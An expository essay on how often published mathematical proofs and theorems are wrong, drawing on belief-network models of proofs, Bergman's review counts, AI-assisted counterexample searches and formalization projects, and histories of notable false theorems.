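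Viteri and DeDeo studied 48 proofs that people had written with the help of Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. The theorems range from the Pythagorean theorem to the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They turned each proof into a network in which every claim is linked to the claims it relies on. The smallest network has 40 claims and the largest, for Euclid's *Elements*, has 174,597. For comparison, they built five smaller networks by hand from human texts, including Euclid's original and Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Coq version of Euclid has nearly 400 steps for every claim that Euclid numbered.

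In both kinds of network, most claims rely directly on only a few others, but a small number are used very often, some of them hundreds of times more than average. This reuse creates many paths between distant parts of a proof.

A computer model simulates the reader. At the start, the simulated reader leans towards believing each claim, with a probability of 75% in the main simulations. It then goes through the proof claim by claim, considering each one about ten times. Each time, it compares its opinion of the claim with its opinions of the neighbouring claims, which are those the claim relies on and those that rely on it. If its opinion of the claim differs from its opinion of most of the neighbours, it switches. Otherwise it usually keeps its opinion, but sometimes switches. The degree of belief in a claim is the share of the time that the simulated reader spends believing it.

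Support therefore runs in two directions. Deduction carries it from premises to conclusions, while what Viteri and DeDeo call abduction carries it back, as when a lemma seems more credible because it leads to something sensible. The equations come from the Ising model, which physicists use to study how neighbouring atoms in a magnet line up. A number β sets the strength of each link, and it corresponds to an error rate of

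e = 1 / (1 + e^(2β)),

where the e on the right is the mathematical constant 2.718…. When β is zero, the error rate is 50% and the links carry no information. When β is about 2.3, the error rate is 1%.

In the model, belief jumps from uncertainty to near-certainty when the error rate falls to roughly 10%, much as a material can suddenly become magnetic when it cools. At an error rate of 1%, belief in the final theorem was above 99% for 36 of the 48 Coq proofs and above 99.9% for 21 of them, and the lowest figure was 93%. Wiles's proof reached 94%, perhaps because a text written for people doesn't mention every use of a common lemma, which leaves fewer visible paths. The network for the four colour theorem has 12,407 claims and reached 98.9%. If those claims formed a single chain with a 1% error rate, the chance that all of them were right would be less than one in 10⁵⁴.

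The jump requires a rough balance between deduction and abduction. In the four colour network, with a 10% error rate for deduction, raising confidence in abduction at first lifts belief in the proof above 90%, but belief falls below 90% again when that confidence reaches 99.99%. When a reader is this sure of their intuitions, a passing doubt about the conclusion spreads back through the proof, and no argument from the axioms can overcome it.

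The networks also contain tightly linked clusters, so the model can assign high confidence to one part of a proof while another part remains in doubt. Viteri and DeDeo suggest that mistakes inside a cluster are more likely to be local and repairable, and that serious ones are more likely to be at the bottlenecks between clusters. This would help a referee with limited time, but Viteri and DeDeo had no collection of invalid proofs to test it on.

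The study measured how claims depend on one another in finished proofs, not any mathematician's beliefs or error rate. Viteri and DeDeo call the error rates at which the jump occurs "cognitively plausible". They assume the two-way updating, though they cite research in which doctoral students in mathematics used computed examples to become more confident of a claim, even after ample time to study a valid proof. The simulation shows that a reader who updated in this way would become certain, but there are several reasons to doubt that this certainty would be justified.

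In the model, premises count like votes. When a step relies on three lemmas, two that the reader believes can outweigh one that the reader rejects, although a valid proof normally needs all three. Many of the paths that produce the jump are therefore not independent arguments, and they would not establish the conclusion if one of the lemmas were false.

The model is also symmetric between truth and falsehood. Given the same proof, a reader who started by assigning each claim a 25% chance of being true, instead of 75%, would become just as certain that the theorem was false. The rule doesn't check whether any step is valid. The model's confidence happened to be correct because a proof assistant had verified all 48 Coq proofs, but an invalid proof with a similar network would have produced the same confidence. Viteri and DeDeo acknowledge that a theorem with an error in its logic could lead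 to many reasonable conclusions and so persuade mathematicians.

The equation x² − 2x = 3, or x(x − 2) = 3, shows how this can happen. Someone who wrongly thinks that one of two factors with product 3 must equal 3 will conclude that x = 3 is a solution. Substituting 3 into the equation confirms it. If this makes them trust the rule, they will also accept x = 5, from x − 2 = 3, which is wrong. The check was good evidence for the solution but poor evidence for the rule, since a false rule can easily give one right answer. Checking a claim's consequences supports the claim when those consequences would probably have failed if it were false. It doesn't when the reader finds the consequences plausible only because of the claim, or when they all depend on the same misread definition.

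### Multiplying uncertain stages

Most mathematical proofs start from premises that nobody disputes, but arguments about history or policy often have doubtful premises as well as doubtful steps. The formula covers both. Suppose an argument needs four independent premises, each with a 90% chance of being true, and its reasoning has a 95% chance of being valid. The argument is sound with probability 0.9⁴ × 0.95, or 62%. If its conclusion has a 30% chance of being true when the argument is unsound, the conclusion's overall probability is 0.62 + 0.38 × 0.3, or about 74%. Stopping at 62% would confuse the chance that the argument is sound with the chance that its conclusion is true.

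Forecasters often multiply for a different reason. The event they are predicting has to pass through several stages, and it cannot happen if any of them fails. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver described six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican presidential nomination might fail, and gave him a 2% chance of winning it. An average chance of 52% per stage produces that figure. Trump won the nomination the following year.

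In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky calls Silver's forecast a clear instance of a general mistake. One failed forecast can't prove that a 2% estimate was unreasonable, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Yudkowsky objects to the method, which he thinks makes almost anything look unlikely. His objection has three parts.

The first part, which *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes, is that people multiply the wrong probabilities. Each stage needs its probability given that all the earlier ones have succeeded, because those successes should change the forecaster's estimates for the later stages. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a candidate is strong and passes each stage 95% of the time, and a 60% chance that the candidate is weak and passes each one 20% of the time. Before the campaign starts, the chance of passing any given stage is 50%. Multiplying six of these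 gives 1.6%, but the real chance of passing all six is 29%, because a candidate who survives the first few stages is almost certainly strong. The same can happen in long derivations. If the first hundred pages of a proof hold up under checking, the author is probably careful, and the estimated error rate for the remaining pages should be lower.

Another part is people's reluctance to give any stage a very high probability. If six stages each have a 95% chance of success, the event has a 74% chance. A cautious forecaster who gives each stage 80% will get 26%. According to the wiki entry *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, readers who have studied overconfidence are especially vulnerable to this mistake, because they have learned to distrust figures such as 90%. Yet in late March 2016 prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of the nomination, which required something like an 80% chance of winning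 enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention.

A listed stage may also be avoidable. If a stage fails 20% of the time but there is a way around half of the failures, its effective chance of success is 90%. Over six such stages, the chance of overall success rises from 26% to 53%. This matters even more for proofs than for forecasts. A false lemma invalidates the proof as written, but the author may be able to replace the lemma, and the theorem may be true even if nobody can.

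Multiplying the probabilities is still valid if every stage is necessary and each probability takes the earlier stages into account, however small the product is. A critic who calls an argument a multiple-stage fallacy therefore has to identify a stage whose probability is too low or that isn't needed. Someone can just as easily make an event look too likely by listing ten independent ways for it to happen and giving each a 5% chance, for a total of 40%. If the true chance of each is 1%, the total should be under 10%.

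The wiki entry warns that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages. One test is to divide the same argument more finely and see whether the answer changes. A stage with an 81% chance of success can be split into two stages at 90% or four at about 95% without changing the product. But a forecaster who gives every stage 80% will get 64% with two stages and 41% with four, only because the argument was divided differently.

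## How often published proofs are wrong

To apply the formula for sound and unsound arguments to a theorem in a journal, we need an estimate of P(A), the chance that a published proof is sound. Mathematicians and computer scientists have strong opinions about P(A) but very little data. *The error rate of algorithm analyses* (Bernstein, 2025) collects opinions on both sides. The cryptography theorist Oded Goldreich wrote in 2007 that flaws in published security proofs are rare. The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky wrote in 2014 that a technical argument by a trusted author "is hardly ever checked in detail" if it resembles arguments known to be correct.

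Bernstein finds that Goldreich gave no evidence and that Voevodsky gave a series of anecdotes. Anecdotes can't establish an error rate without the total number of published proofs. Twenty notorious false theorems are compatible with an error rate of one in three or one in ten thousand. Some people's use of computers to verify proofs doesn't settle the rate either. Bernstein notes that their belief that errors are common probably comes from the same anecdotes, and that he verifies proofs partly because he enjoys explaining them to a computer.

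### What one careful reader found

The only count based on a close reading of the proofs is Lamport's, which he made from George Bergman's reviews. Bergman wrote them for *Mathematical Reviews*, which publishes short reviews of articles that have already appeared. Of the 84 papers Bergman reviewed, 28 (a third) had errors and 11 (13%) had incorrect results. Lamport counted only errors he considered serious, leaving out mistakes that were easy to correct.

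Lamport classified most of the reviews twice. In the 1990s he judged that 17 of the first 51 reported errors. About 25 years later he reclassified what he believed were the same 51 and again counted 17, but he classified one borderline review in the way that reproduced the old total, so the agreement is a little less impressive than it looks. The remaining 33 reviews added 11 papers with errors, also a third, but only three with incorrect results, compared with eight in the first 51.

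For ten years Lamport misquoted his own figure. In talks he said that about a third of published, refereed mathematics papers contain incorrect theorems. Lamport (2019), in *Errors in Proofs*, apologised for this and explained that he should have said incorrect proofs or theorems. The formula for sound and unsound arguments gives the size of the mistake. Bergman reported no error in 56 of the 84 papers, and in 17 of the other 28 he reported no false result. If a sound proof guarantees its theorem, the share of papers with no false result reported is

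1 × 56/84 + 17/28 × 28/84 = 73/84, or about 87%.

The proofs held up in two thirds of the papers, and the results held up in nearly seven eighths (87%). The 87% probably overestimates the share of papers with only true results, because it includes 17 papers whose proofs Bergman showed to be faulty but whose theorems he did not show to be true. If half of those 17 contained a false theorem, the figure would be 77%. Any error he overlooked could lower it further.

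The 84 papers were not a random sample of mathematics. All of them were in Bergman's specialty, ring theory, and Bernstein points out that the way papers came to Bergman for review may have introduced a further bias. Even if the sample had been random, chance alone would leave a range of roughly 24% to 44% for the share of papers with serious errors and 7% to 22% for the share with incorrect results. Lamport also published no list of the errors, so a sceptic cannot spot-check a few of them without redoing the classification.

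Lamport knows of no reason to expect other fields to be much different, but Bernstein can easily imagine some. In certain fields, progress comes from combining many existing results, and a proof that relies on many theorems loses its support if even one of them is wrong. In Bergman's own sample, two of the first eight papers with incorrect results were wrong because they built on two other papers that he had found to be incorrect. The errors are therefore not independent, so the 84 papers provide somewhat less information than 84 independent ones would. Another two of the papers only corrected mistakes that Bergman had reported earlier. Without those two, 28 of 82 papers, or 34%, had errors.

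If a third of papers contain a serious error, the share of proofs that do is lower, because most mathematics papers contain several proofs. If every paper had ten, and each proof failed independently at the same rate, a failure rate of 4% per proof would put a serious error in a third of the papers. The rate per proof is more relevant to someone relying on one lemma from a long paper, and the rate per paper to someone who needs every result in it.

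### Why published corrections undercount errors

Counting published corrections is much less work than reading proofs. In *Errors and corrections in mathematics literature* (2013), Joseph Grcar counted errata and corrigenda, the notices journals publish to correct earlier papers. According to Bernstein, Grcar found that well under 1% of papers in almost every area of mathematics had received one. If Bergman's figure of a third of papers being seriously flawed were typical, fewer than one in 33 of those flawed papers would get a published correction.

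Grcar concluded that the rate is low because mathematicians rarely publish corrections, and he suspected that a cultural emphasis on perfection discourages people from discussing mistakes. He also observed that editorial guidelines in mathematics give correction procedures much less prominence than those in other sciences do. Grcar saw no reason to believe that mathematicians make fewer mistakes than other researchers. Bernstein thinks this part of the argument is weak, since one obvious reason is that pure logic can in principle settle whether a complete proof is correct, which is not true of a biology experiment.

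That objection affects the comparison with other sciences, but errata are still a poor measure of how many errors there are. An erratum appears only if a reader notices the mistake and tells the author or the journal, the author agrees, and somebody writes and publishes the notice. If each of these four steps happened half the time once the earlier ones had happened, only about 6% of mistakes would lead to an erratum.

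Castillo-Ramirez (2026), a mathematician, writes in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* that mathematicians are used to finding mistakes in published work, but that the paper usually stays as it is and the correction is passed on only by word of mouth among specialists. He wants every paper to have a public record of reported mistakes and whether anyone has confirmed or fixed them.

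Authors who retract a theorem often cannot say whether it is false. Bernstein lists three papers in the *Annals of Mathematics* and *Inventiones Mathematicae*, two of the most prestigious journals, whose authors withdrew a main result three to nine years after publication. In each case, the authors announced only that they no longer had a proof. A count of corrections therefore mixes flawed proofs with false theorems, and it misses most cases of both.

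### Searching for counterexamples

In October 2026 MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics, released a study of theorems in papers on arXiv, a public server where authors post papers without refereeing, though many later appear in journals. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the papers' main theorems and searched for counterexamples, which are cases where a theorem fails. One counterexample is enough to show that a theorem is false as stated. A further step verified each counterexample and graded its severity. Tim Gehrunger, one of the five researchers, gives the results in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

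| Result of the search | 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers from August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 6% | 1.5% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30% | 16% |
| Edge case: the intent is clear, but the literal wording fails | 28% | 22% |
| No counterexample found | 36% | 61% |

How common false theorems are depends almost entirely on which errors one counts. If any counterexample makes a theorem false, 64% of the earlier papers had a false main theorem, but most mathematicians would find that absurd. The share falls to 36% without edge cases, such as a theorem stated for every whole number n that fails when n is 1, although the author obviously had larger numbers in mind. It falls to 6% if one counts only the claims that need reworking.

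The share of papers with major errors fell by three quarters in the last two months, from 39 of 656 to two of 137. At the old rate, about eight of the 137 would have had major errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but two cases are too few to estimate the new rate precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 5%. The rise in papers with no counterexample, from 36% to 61%, is based on much larger counts.

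Gehrunger thinks some authors had probably already checked their drafts with an AI model and fixed the errors it found. Over a quarter of the papers posted in those two months acknowledged some use of AI, and colleagues have told him that such checks sometimes catch serious mistakes. But he also suggests that newer papers are partly AI-generated, and that errors in an AI-generated argument may be harder for a model to find. If so, part of the fall is due to the model missing more errors.

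Even if Gehrunger's preferred explanation is entirely correct, the figures may overstate how much the papers have improved. Suppose ten papers in a hundred have a false main theorem, and AI models can find a counterexample in six of those ten. If all the authors run an AI check and correct those six, a later search by a similar model will find nothing. The measured rate will have dropped from 6% to zero, but the true rate only from 10% to 4%.

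This kind of search cannot detect a flawed proof of a true theorem, because a true theorem has no counterexamples. Such a paper would go in the bottom row of the table, where as many as 17 of Bergman's 28 papers with errors could have ended up. The search would also miss some false theorems. If a theorem says that an object with certain properties exists, no single example can refute it.

At least 6% of the papers in this set therefore have serious errors, as long as the counterexamples are right. Bergman found 28 papers with errors for every 11 with incorrect results. At that ratio, if 6% of papers have a badly false theorem, then roughly 15% have a seriously flawed proof. This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, because the ratio comes from one part of algebra and Bergman looked at whole papers, while GPT-6.1 Sol looked only at main theorems.

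Castillo-Ramirez's own audit was less systematic but covered proofs as well. Over a few months, he had AI models check a few dozen published papers in areas that interested him. The models flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed the mistakes in all five. Some of the papers stated theorems that had counterexamples. Another was a 2023 paper he co-wrote, whose proof misdescribes certain transformations, though the theorem still seems to hold. His co-author had noticed the same problem a few months earlier.

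If "a few dozen" means 36, five papers is 14%, close to Bergman's share of papers with incorrect results and well below his share with errors of any kind. The comparison is weak, partly because Castillo-Ramirez chose the papers himself, including one he already had doubts about, which raises the rate. He also says he does not know how many mistakes the models missed in the papers they passed, and finding them would raise the rate further.

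### Correcting a count for false alarms and missed errors

When a machine does the reading, the number of flags is not the number of errors. Some flags are false alarms, and some errors get no flag. Two quantities connect the two counts. Precision is the share of flags that point to real errors, and recall is the share of real errors that get a flag. Then

real errors ≈ flags × precision ÷ recall.

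*To Err Is Human* is the one large audit that estimated both the precision and the recall of its checker. It used GPT-5 to check 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and a journal, TMLR, only for objective mistakes such as wrong formulas, invalid derivations and contradictions between text and tables. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 possible mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. The researchers examined 316 flags by hand and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. To estimate recall, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them.

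Putting these into the formula gives 4.66 × 0.83 ÷ 0.60, or about 6.5 mistakes per paper. This estimate assumes that planted mistakes are as hard to find as natural ones. The 316 flags were also not typical, since they all came from papers in which the checker had flagged something potentially serious. Still, false alarms and misses partly cancel, and the raw count is more likely to be too low than too high.

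Very few of those mistakes would invalidate a proof. The checker flagged a "potentially substantive" mistake in 24% of the ICLR papers, 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 36% of the TMLR papers. That category includes invalid proofs and wrong formulas in main results, but also anything that might change how a typical reader interprets the findings. One paper, for example, overstated the size of a dataset a hundredfold. The checker and the human reviewers also disagreed about which mistakes were substantive. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker put 76 in that category and the reviewers put 86, with 62 in both groups. The percentages of papers flagged are similar to Bergman's third, but they don't measure the same thing.

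A large count of flagged errors can be very misleading without an estimate of how many of the flags are correct. In November 2026 a widely shared post announced that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. Durrett (2026), in *In defense of astrophysics*, looked into the claim with the astrophysicist Paul Torrey, who examined a few of the flags on papers he knew. The first "error" on the list concerned a paper that said its simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous, but it was supported by evidence and was not an error. The post's figure of 50,000 audited papers was also misleading, because nearly all of them got only a shallow screening for things like plagiarism and retractions. The 872 flags came from 659 papers.

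Flagged errors tend to be easier to confirm or dismiss in mathematics. Castillo-Ramirez notes that if someone tells him a lemma fails for n = 2 and shows him why, he can confirm it in a few minutes. Deciding whether a simulation "matches" observations takes judgment, and experts can reasonably disagree. This may explain some of the gap between Castillo-Ramirez's experience, in which all five flagged errors were real, and Torrey's.

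### Why a formal refutation may not refute the paper

A proof assistant accepts a counterexample only if every step checks, but this may not eliminate false alarms. In the first week of December 2026, Google DeepMind put online the largest collection so far of research papers rewritten in Lean, a proof assistant. Its Gemini 4 model did most of the rewriting. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) puts the total at 27,939 papers. Noles's *DeepMind turned 28,000 papers into code* reports that 1,109 of them, or 4%, have a section headed "Refuted Key Results". The share is 2.1% for mathematics papers and 5.9% for computer science papers.

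The Czech news item *Google DeepMind obrací role a nechává AI prověřovat lidskou matematiku*, by miho, gives a different total for the collection, 25,031 papers. It also reports that about 4% were refuted, and that 75% drew lesser objections, such as differences in wording. Miho stresses that none of these percentages is a rate of confirmed errors.

Gemini 4 translates a paper's claim into Lean. When it cannot prove the translated claim, it sometimes looks for a counterexample, and Lean checks that the counterexample works. This check proves that the formal statement is false, but not that the translation was faithful. For example, Lean can refute the natural two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, although the theorem itself is true. If Gemini 4 made a key result refutable by mistranslating it in just one paper in 25, that alone would account for all 1,109.

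Google DeepMind's project website, *Formal Papers*, warns that the faithfulness of the statements is experimental and requires human verification. False alarms can come from mistranslation, from a condition that the paper leaves implicit because everyone in the field assumes it, or from using an outdated version of the paper. The Chinese outlet 新智元 found in *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026) that the records carry labels meaning that an AI agent had reviewed the work and nobody had contacted the original authors.

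Some correct refutations expose only minor errors. One paper on Bayesian learning assumed that a loss function, which measures how badly a model fits its data, always reaches its lowest value somewhere. Gemini 4 produced a function that approaches zero without reaching it, as 1/x does when x grows. The error affected several theorems, but adding the missing condition repairs them, and the project's own notes describe the problem as a repairable gap. It might well have counted as minor in the MathArena study.

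The other 96% of the collection could also contain errors. Where a proof depends on a known result that nobody has yet formalised, the project adds that result as an axiom, which it calls a "megatheorem". The Lean proof then establishes the theorem only if the megatheorem is true and Gemini 4 stated it correctly. A Lean proof also supports the theorem, not necessarily the published proof of it. If Gemini 4 had to depart from the published argument, that argument could still be flawed.

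The collection could become the best evidence on false theorems once mathematicians have checked a random sample of the 1,109, perhaps a hundred. For now, its 2.1% for mathematics counts only suspected errors. That is lower than MathArena's 6%, but the two searches covered different papers, and a translation that adds a missing condition would hide the kind of error that a counterexample search finds.

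### What range the evidence supports

Bernstein proposes a way to find, with high assurance, an interval that contains the true error rate of a specified pool of algorithm analyses. Bernstein argues that the work is feasible and that the interval would be much narrower than 0% to 100%.

Confirmed errors set the lower bound on the error rate in a group of papers, and verified proofs set the upper bound. Suppose investigators check 100 papers, confirm serious errors in 15, fully verify the proofs in 60, and leave 25 unresolved. The error rate among the 100 is then between 15% and 40%. Resolving more of the 25 would narrow that range.

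By this standard, the existing counts give only lower bounds. Bergman's errors, if Lamport classified them correctly, show that at least 33% of his 84 papers were flawed. Nobody has certified the other 56, so strictly speaking the upper bound is still 100%. MathArena's 6% is also only a lower bound. Formal verification could provide upper bounds, provided that people also confirm that the formal statements match the published ones.

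Any narrower estimate requires judgment. Most papers contain small errors. In more than half of MathArena's earlier papers, a main theorem failed in a minor way or in an edge case, and almost every AI paper had at least one flagged mistake.

The measured share of papers with a theorem that is false in a way that matters ranges from 1.5% in the latest MathArena group to 13% in Bergman's sample, which counted any incorrect result, not only the main ones. A range of 1% to 15% covers all of these measurements.

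The rate of serious flaws in proofs is the least certain, because Bergman's figure of one third is the only direct count. The rate must be at least as high as the rate of false theorems, since a false theorem has no sound proof, and sampling error in Bergman's figure could put it as high as 44%. The range is therefore roughly 5% to 45% of papers. A reader could reasonably start with 20% for a serious flaw in some proof and 8% for a false result, then adjust for the field, the author and how many people have since used the paper. These starting estimates keep Bergman's ratio between flawed proofs and false results, but neither is reliable to within a factor of two.

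None of these studies relates the error rate to the length of a proof, though *To Err Is Human* comes nearest. It found that the number of flagged mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The rise could be due to longer files, because the conference began requiring appendices in the main file only in 2024. But the rise remained when the researchers ran the checker on just the first ten pages of each paper, so length does not explain all of it. The test was designed to remove the effect of length, so it does not show how large that effect is.

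The gap matters a lot for long proofs. If the papers Bergman reviewed averaged 20 pages and every page carried the same risk, a third of papers having serious errors would mean a 2% risk per page, and a 200-page proof would have a 98% chance of containing at least one serious error. If the risk instead comes from a few difficult lemmas, and long papers have no more of those than short ones, the 200-page proof has the same one-in-three chance as the rest. The published data are compatible with both. Bergman's reviews are still available to subscribers of the American Mathematical Society's database, so someone could probably look up the page counts of the 28 papers with errors and the 56 without in an afternoon.

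## How false theorems survive, spread and are found

In November 1994, members of a mailing list on computer-checked mathematics were arguing about whether false theorems do any harm. In *Errors in Mathematics*, Mumford (1994) replied to a member who thought the group had yet to find a false theorem. Every example so far, such as the four colour theorem, had turned out to be a true result with a faulty proof. The same member had never met a false theorem that served as a foundation for others "with disastrous results". By then, mathematicians had been relying on a false theorem by Jan-Erik Roos for 33 years and on a false claim by Baker for 24, but nobody had yet reported either error.

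The table gives the histories of these two and five others, from a list that the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein keeps in *Proof errors*.

| Claim | Published | Error reported | Who reported it | Status of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker, on entire functions | 1970 | 2018 | Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith, crediting Duval | False |
| Roby, Lemma 8 | 1976 | 2024 | Buzzard, after work on formalising it | Seems to be false |
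| Roos, on limits | 1961 | 2002 | Neeman | False without an extra condition |
| Biss, a 2002 paper | 2002 | 2017 | Biss | Retracted |
| Rogaway, on the security of OCB2 | 2004 | 2018 | Inoue and Minematsu | False |
| Alesker, Theorem A | 1999 | 2007 | Alesker | Unknown when retracted |
| Biss and Farb | 2005 | 2009 | Biss and Farb | Open when retracted |

The dates are those of the reports Bernstein cites, and some specialists may have known about the errors earlier. The list also includes only errors that somebody has found. If other errors from the 1970s remain undiscovered, the typical lifetime of an error is longer than these cases suggest.

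### True in the familiar cases

Roos's theorem concerns infinite sequences of algebraic objects in which each object maps to the one before it. Relationships that hold at every finite stage of such a sequence can fail in the limit, and a quantity written lim¹ measures this failure. For abelian groups, where the order in which two elements are combined doesn't matter, lim¹ is zero whenever the sequence meets a standard requirement called the Mittag-Leffler condition. Roos claimed the same for a large class of more abstract settings. Amnon Neeman, who outlined a counterexample in 2002, wrote that many people had "known and used" the result.

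The theorem is true for abelian groups, so testing it on them would not have revealed the error. Roos showed in 2006 that the general version also holds under one additional condition, which abelian groups satisfy. The error therefore had little effect on people who had used the theorem only in familiar settings, but those who had used it in full generality had to check whether their own case met the new condition.

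Baker's claim concerns functions such as the exponential, which are smooth everywhere on the complex plane but are not polynomials. The exponential, for example, sends infinitely many separate patches into a small disc around 1, with one patch around each whole multiple of 2πi. Baker's argument implied that if two regions have no holes and do not overlap, then for at least one of them, the points that such a function sends into it form more than one patch. Julien Duval noticed a flaw in the argument. Lasse Rempe-Gillen and Dave Sixsmith then showed that the claim itself is false, so the flaw cannot be repaired.

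By then, others had reused Baker's argument to extend his result. Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith published their refutation with a description of the error and a summary of the affected papers, which is more help than most readers of a flawed paper get.

### Trusted authors and unchecked steps

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, came to distrust informal checking because of his own mistakes. In *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014), he described a paper of his that several groups of mathematicians had studied in seminars and used in their work since 1993. None of them noticed a mistake in the proof of a key lemma. The mistake was found in 1999–2000, when Voevodsky gave a series of lectures and Pierre Deligne, another Fields medallist, took notes and checked every step. The lemma could not be repaired as stated, but Voevodsky proved a weaker and more complicated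 one that was enough for all the applications. He published the corrected argument in 2006.

This episode led him to remark that people hardly ever check familiar-looking arguments by trusted authors in detail. The number of people who have read an argument is therefore a poor guide to how thoroughly it has been checked. Ten seminars would together have had an 89% chance of catching the mistake if each had an independent 20% chance, but no chance if all ten took the lemma on trust because it looked routine.

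Another of Voevodsky's errors survived an open challenge. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted a paper implying that a result Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov had published around 1990 could not be true. Simpson had not found the wrong step in their proof, and Voevodsky and Kapranov had already convinced each other that a similar objection did not apply. Voevodsky kept believing the result until autumn 2013. Simpson's counterexample was complicated enough to be a long derivation itself, so readers had to decide which of the two arguments contained the mistake.

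Deference to famous authors goes back to at least the 1880s. In 1888, Henri Poincaré submitted a paper that claimed to prove the stability of the solar system, and it won a prize competition. Edvard Phragmén, who was preparing it for print, found parts of it hard to follow. *Some Instructive Mathematical Errors* (Brent, 2021) quotes him as writing that he would not hesitate to call one point a great mistake if the author were anybody else. Poincaré admitted the error in December 1889, a year after Phragmén's remark. The journal had already printed the paper and had to recall the copies it had sent out.

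Readers can also find a minor error in a paper and miss a more serious one. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) described receiving a counterexample to a lemma in one of their papers from someone they suspected of using AI. The counterexample was right, but the theorem didn't need the lemma. Earlier in the paper, the authors had misdescribed a definition that all the later statements depended on, and neither this reader nor the referee had noticed. The mathematician believes the problem can be fixed.

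Formalising a proof forces people to spell out steps that a trusting reader would skip, whoever wrote it. This led people to doubt Norbert Roby's 1976 lemma after 48 years. In his account of the episode, Kevin Buzzard also mentions errors in a 1978 book appendix by Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus on the same subject, so a second source did not guarantee a correct proof.

### How an error reaches other papers

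One of Brent's cases is simple enough to follow from the wrong equation to the paper that inherited it. It involves two infinite sums, one over all positive whole numbers and the other over the primes:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

P(s) = 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ + 1/7ˢ + …

In 2016 Vassilev-Missana published an identity in a refereed journal that amounts to

2/ζ(s) = 2 − 2P(s) + P(s)² − P(2s).

Five years later, Léo Agélas sent Brent a claimed proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to a larger family of functions. He had borrowed Vassilev-Missana's argument to prove a broader version of the identity, and called this the heart of the proof.

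Brent tested the identity at s = 2. The left side is 12/π², or about 1.2159, and the right side is about 1.2230. The difference is too large to be a rounding error, so the identity is false and Agélas's proof, which relies on it, is invalid.

The mistake can also be seen without a computer. Expanding the left side gives a term for 30, which is 2 × 3 × 5. The right side has no such term, because it never multiplies more than two primes together. In effect, the identity cuts off an infinite expansion after the products of two primes.

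Brent recommends checking identities numerically whenever convenient, and one line of arithmetic would have stopped this error twice. But most theorems, including Roos's, cannot be tested this way.

Some errors affect many more results. In 2022 seven researchers, including Fernando Brandão and Martin Plenio, reported an error in Brandão and Plenio's 2010 proof in quantum information theory. They warned that its main result was no longer known to hold, which put a number of established results in question. New proofs of the main result appeared in 2024, but for two years anyone using the results that depended on it had to treat them as conditional. At the start of 2025, Daniel Litt described a similar problem, in which an attempt to prove a conjecture ran into one wrong, recently published paper after another. George Bergman had met the same problem among the papers he reviewed.

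Corrections spread more slowly than theorems. Dennis Hofheinz, Kathrin Hövelmanns and Eike Kiltz published a cryptography paper in 2017, and the next year Bernstein and Edoardo Persichetti gave counterexamples to two of its theorems, under a plausible assumption. Hofheinz, Hövelmanns and Kiltz added an erratum to the online version in 2021. Many known errors never get an erratum. Castillo-Ramirez suggests that journals catch more errors before publication by running an AI check on each submission and asking referees to examine any concrete objections it produces.

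### When someone is looking for the exception

The false theorem about OCB2 had consequences outside mathematics. OCB2 is a method of authenticated encryption, which keeps a message secret and lets the recipient detect tampering. Phillip Rogaway published a proof of its security in 2004, and the method became an international standard. In 2018, Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found an error in the proof and presented practical attacks on OCB2.

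A security proof usually shows that anyone who could break a method could also break a simpler component that people believe to be safe. If the proof is wrong, the method may still be secure, but an exception matters more in security than in pure mathematics. Roos's theorem did limited harm because its users mostly worked in settings where it was true, whereas an attacker chooses the setting and will look for the case that the proof overlooked.

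In 2007, David McGrew and Scott Fluhrer published a security proof for XCB, an encryption scheme considered for uses including disk encryption. The proof stood for 17 years, until two teams independently reported an error in it within a week of each other in autumn 2024. Perhaps the error was never especially hard to find, and few people had looked.

### The classification of finite simple groups

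Mumford (1994) wrote that articles contain many errors, but that there seems to be a "self-rectifying principle". The best test of that idea so far is a proof of about 15,000 pages.

A group describes symmetry. For example, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. Finite groups are built from simple groups, much as whole numbers are built from primes. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that every such group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles.

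A typical error in classifying mathematical objects is to leave one off the list. John Thompson, who received a Fields Medal in 1970 for his part in the classification of finite simple groups, admits in *Nonsolvable finite groups all of whose local subgroups are solvable, VI* (1974) that he had missed a group in his earlier treatment of one case. His main theorem was therefore false as stated, but adding the missing simple group to its list made it true.

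On October 26, 2026, the company Axiom Math released a complete Lean proof of the classification. Its staff had directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of code. The work exposed many problems in the published arguments, mostly misprints, wrong table entries and missing conditions. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) also counts 34 "noteworthy deviations" from the published record that the team had to resolve. According to Bernstein, the accompanying paper, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, gives counterexamples to more than 30 published claims. These are presumably much the same as the 34 deviations.

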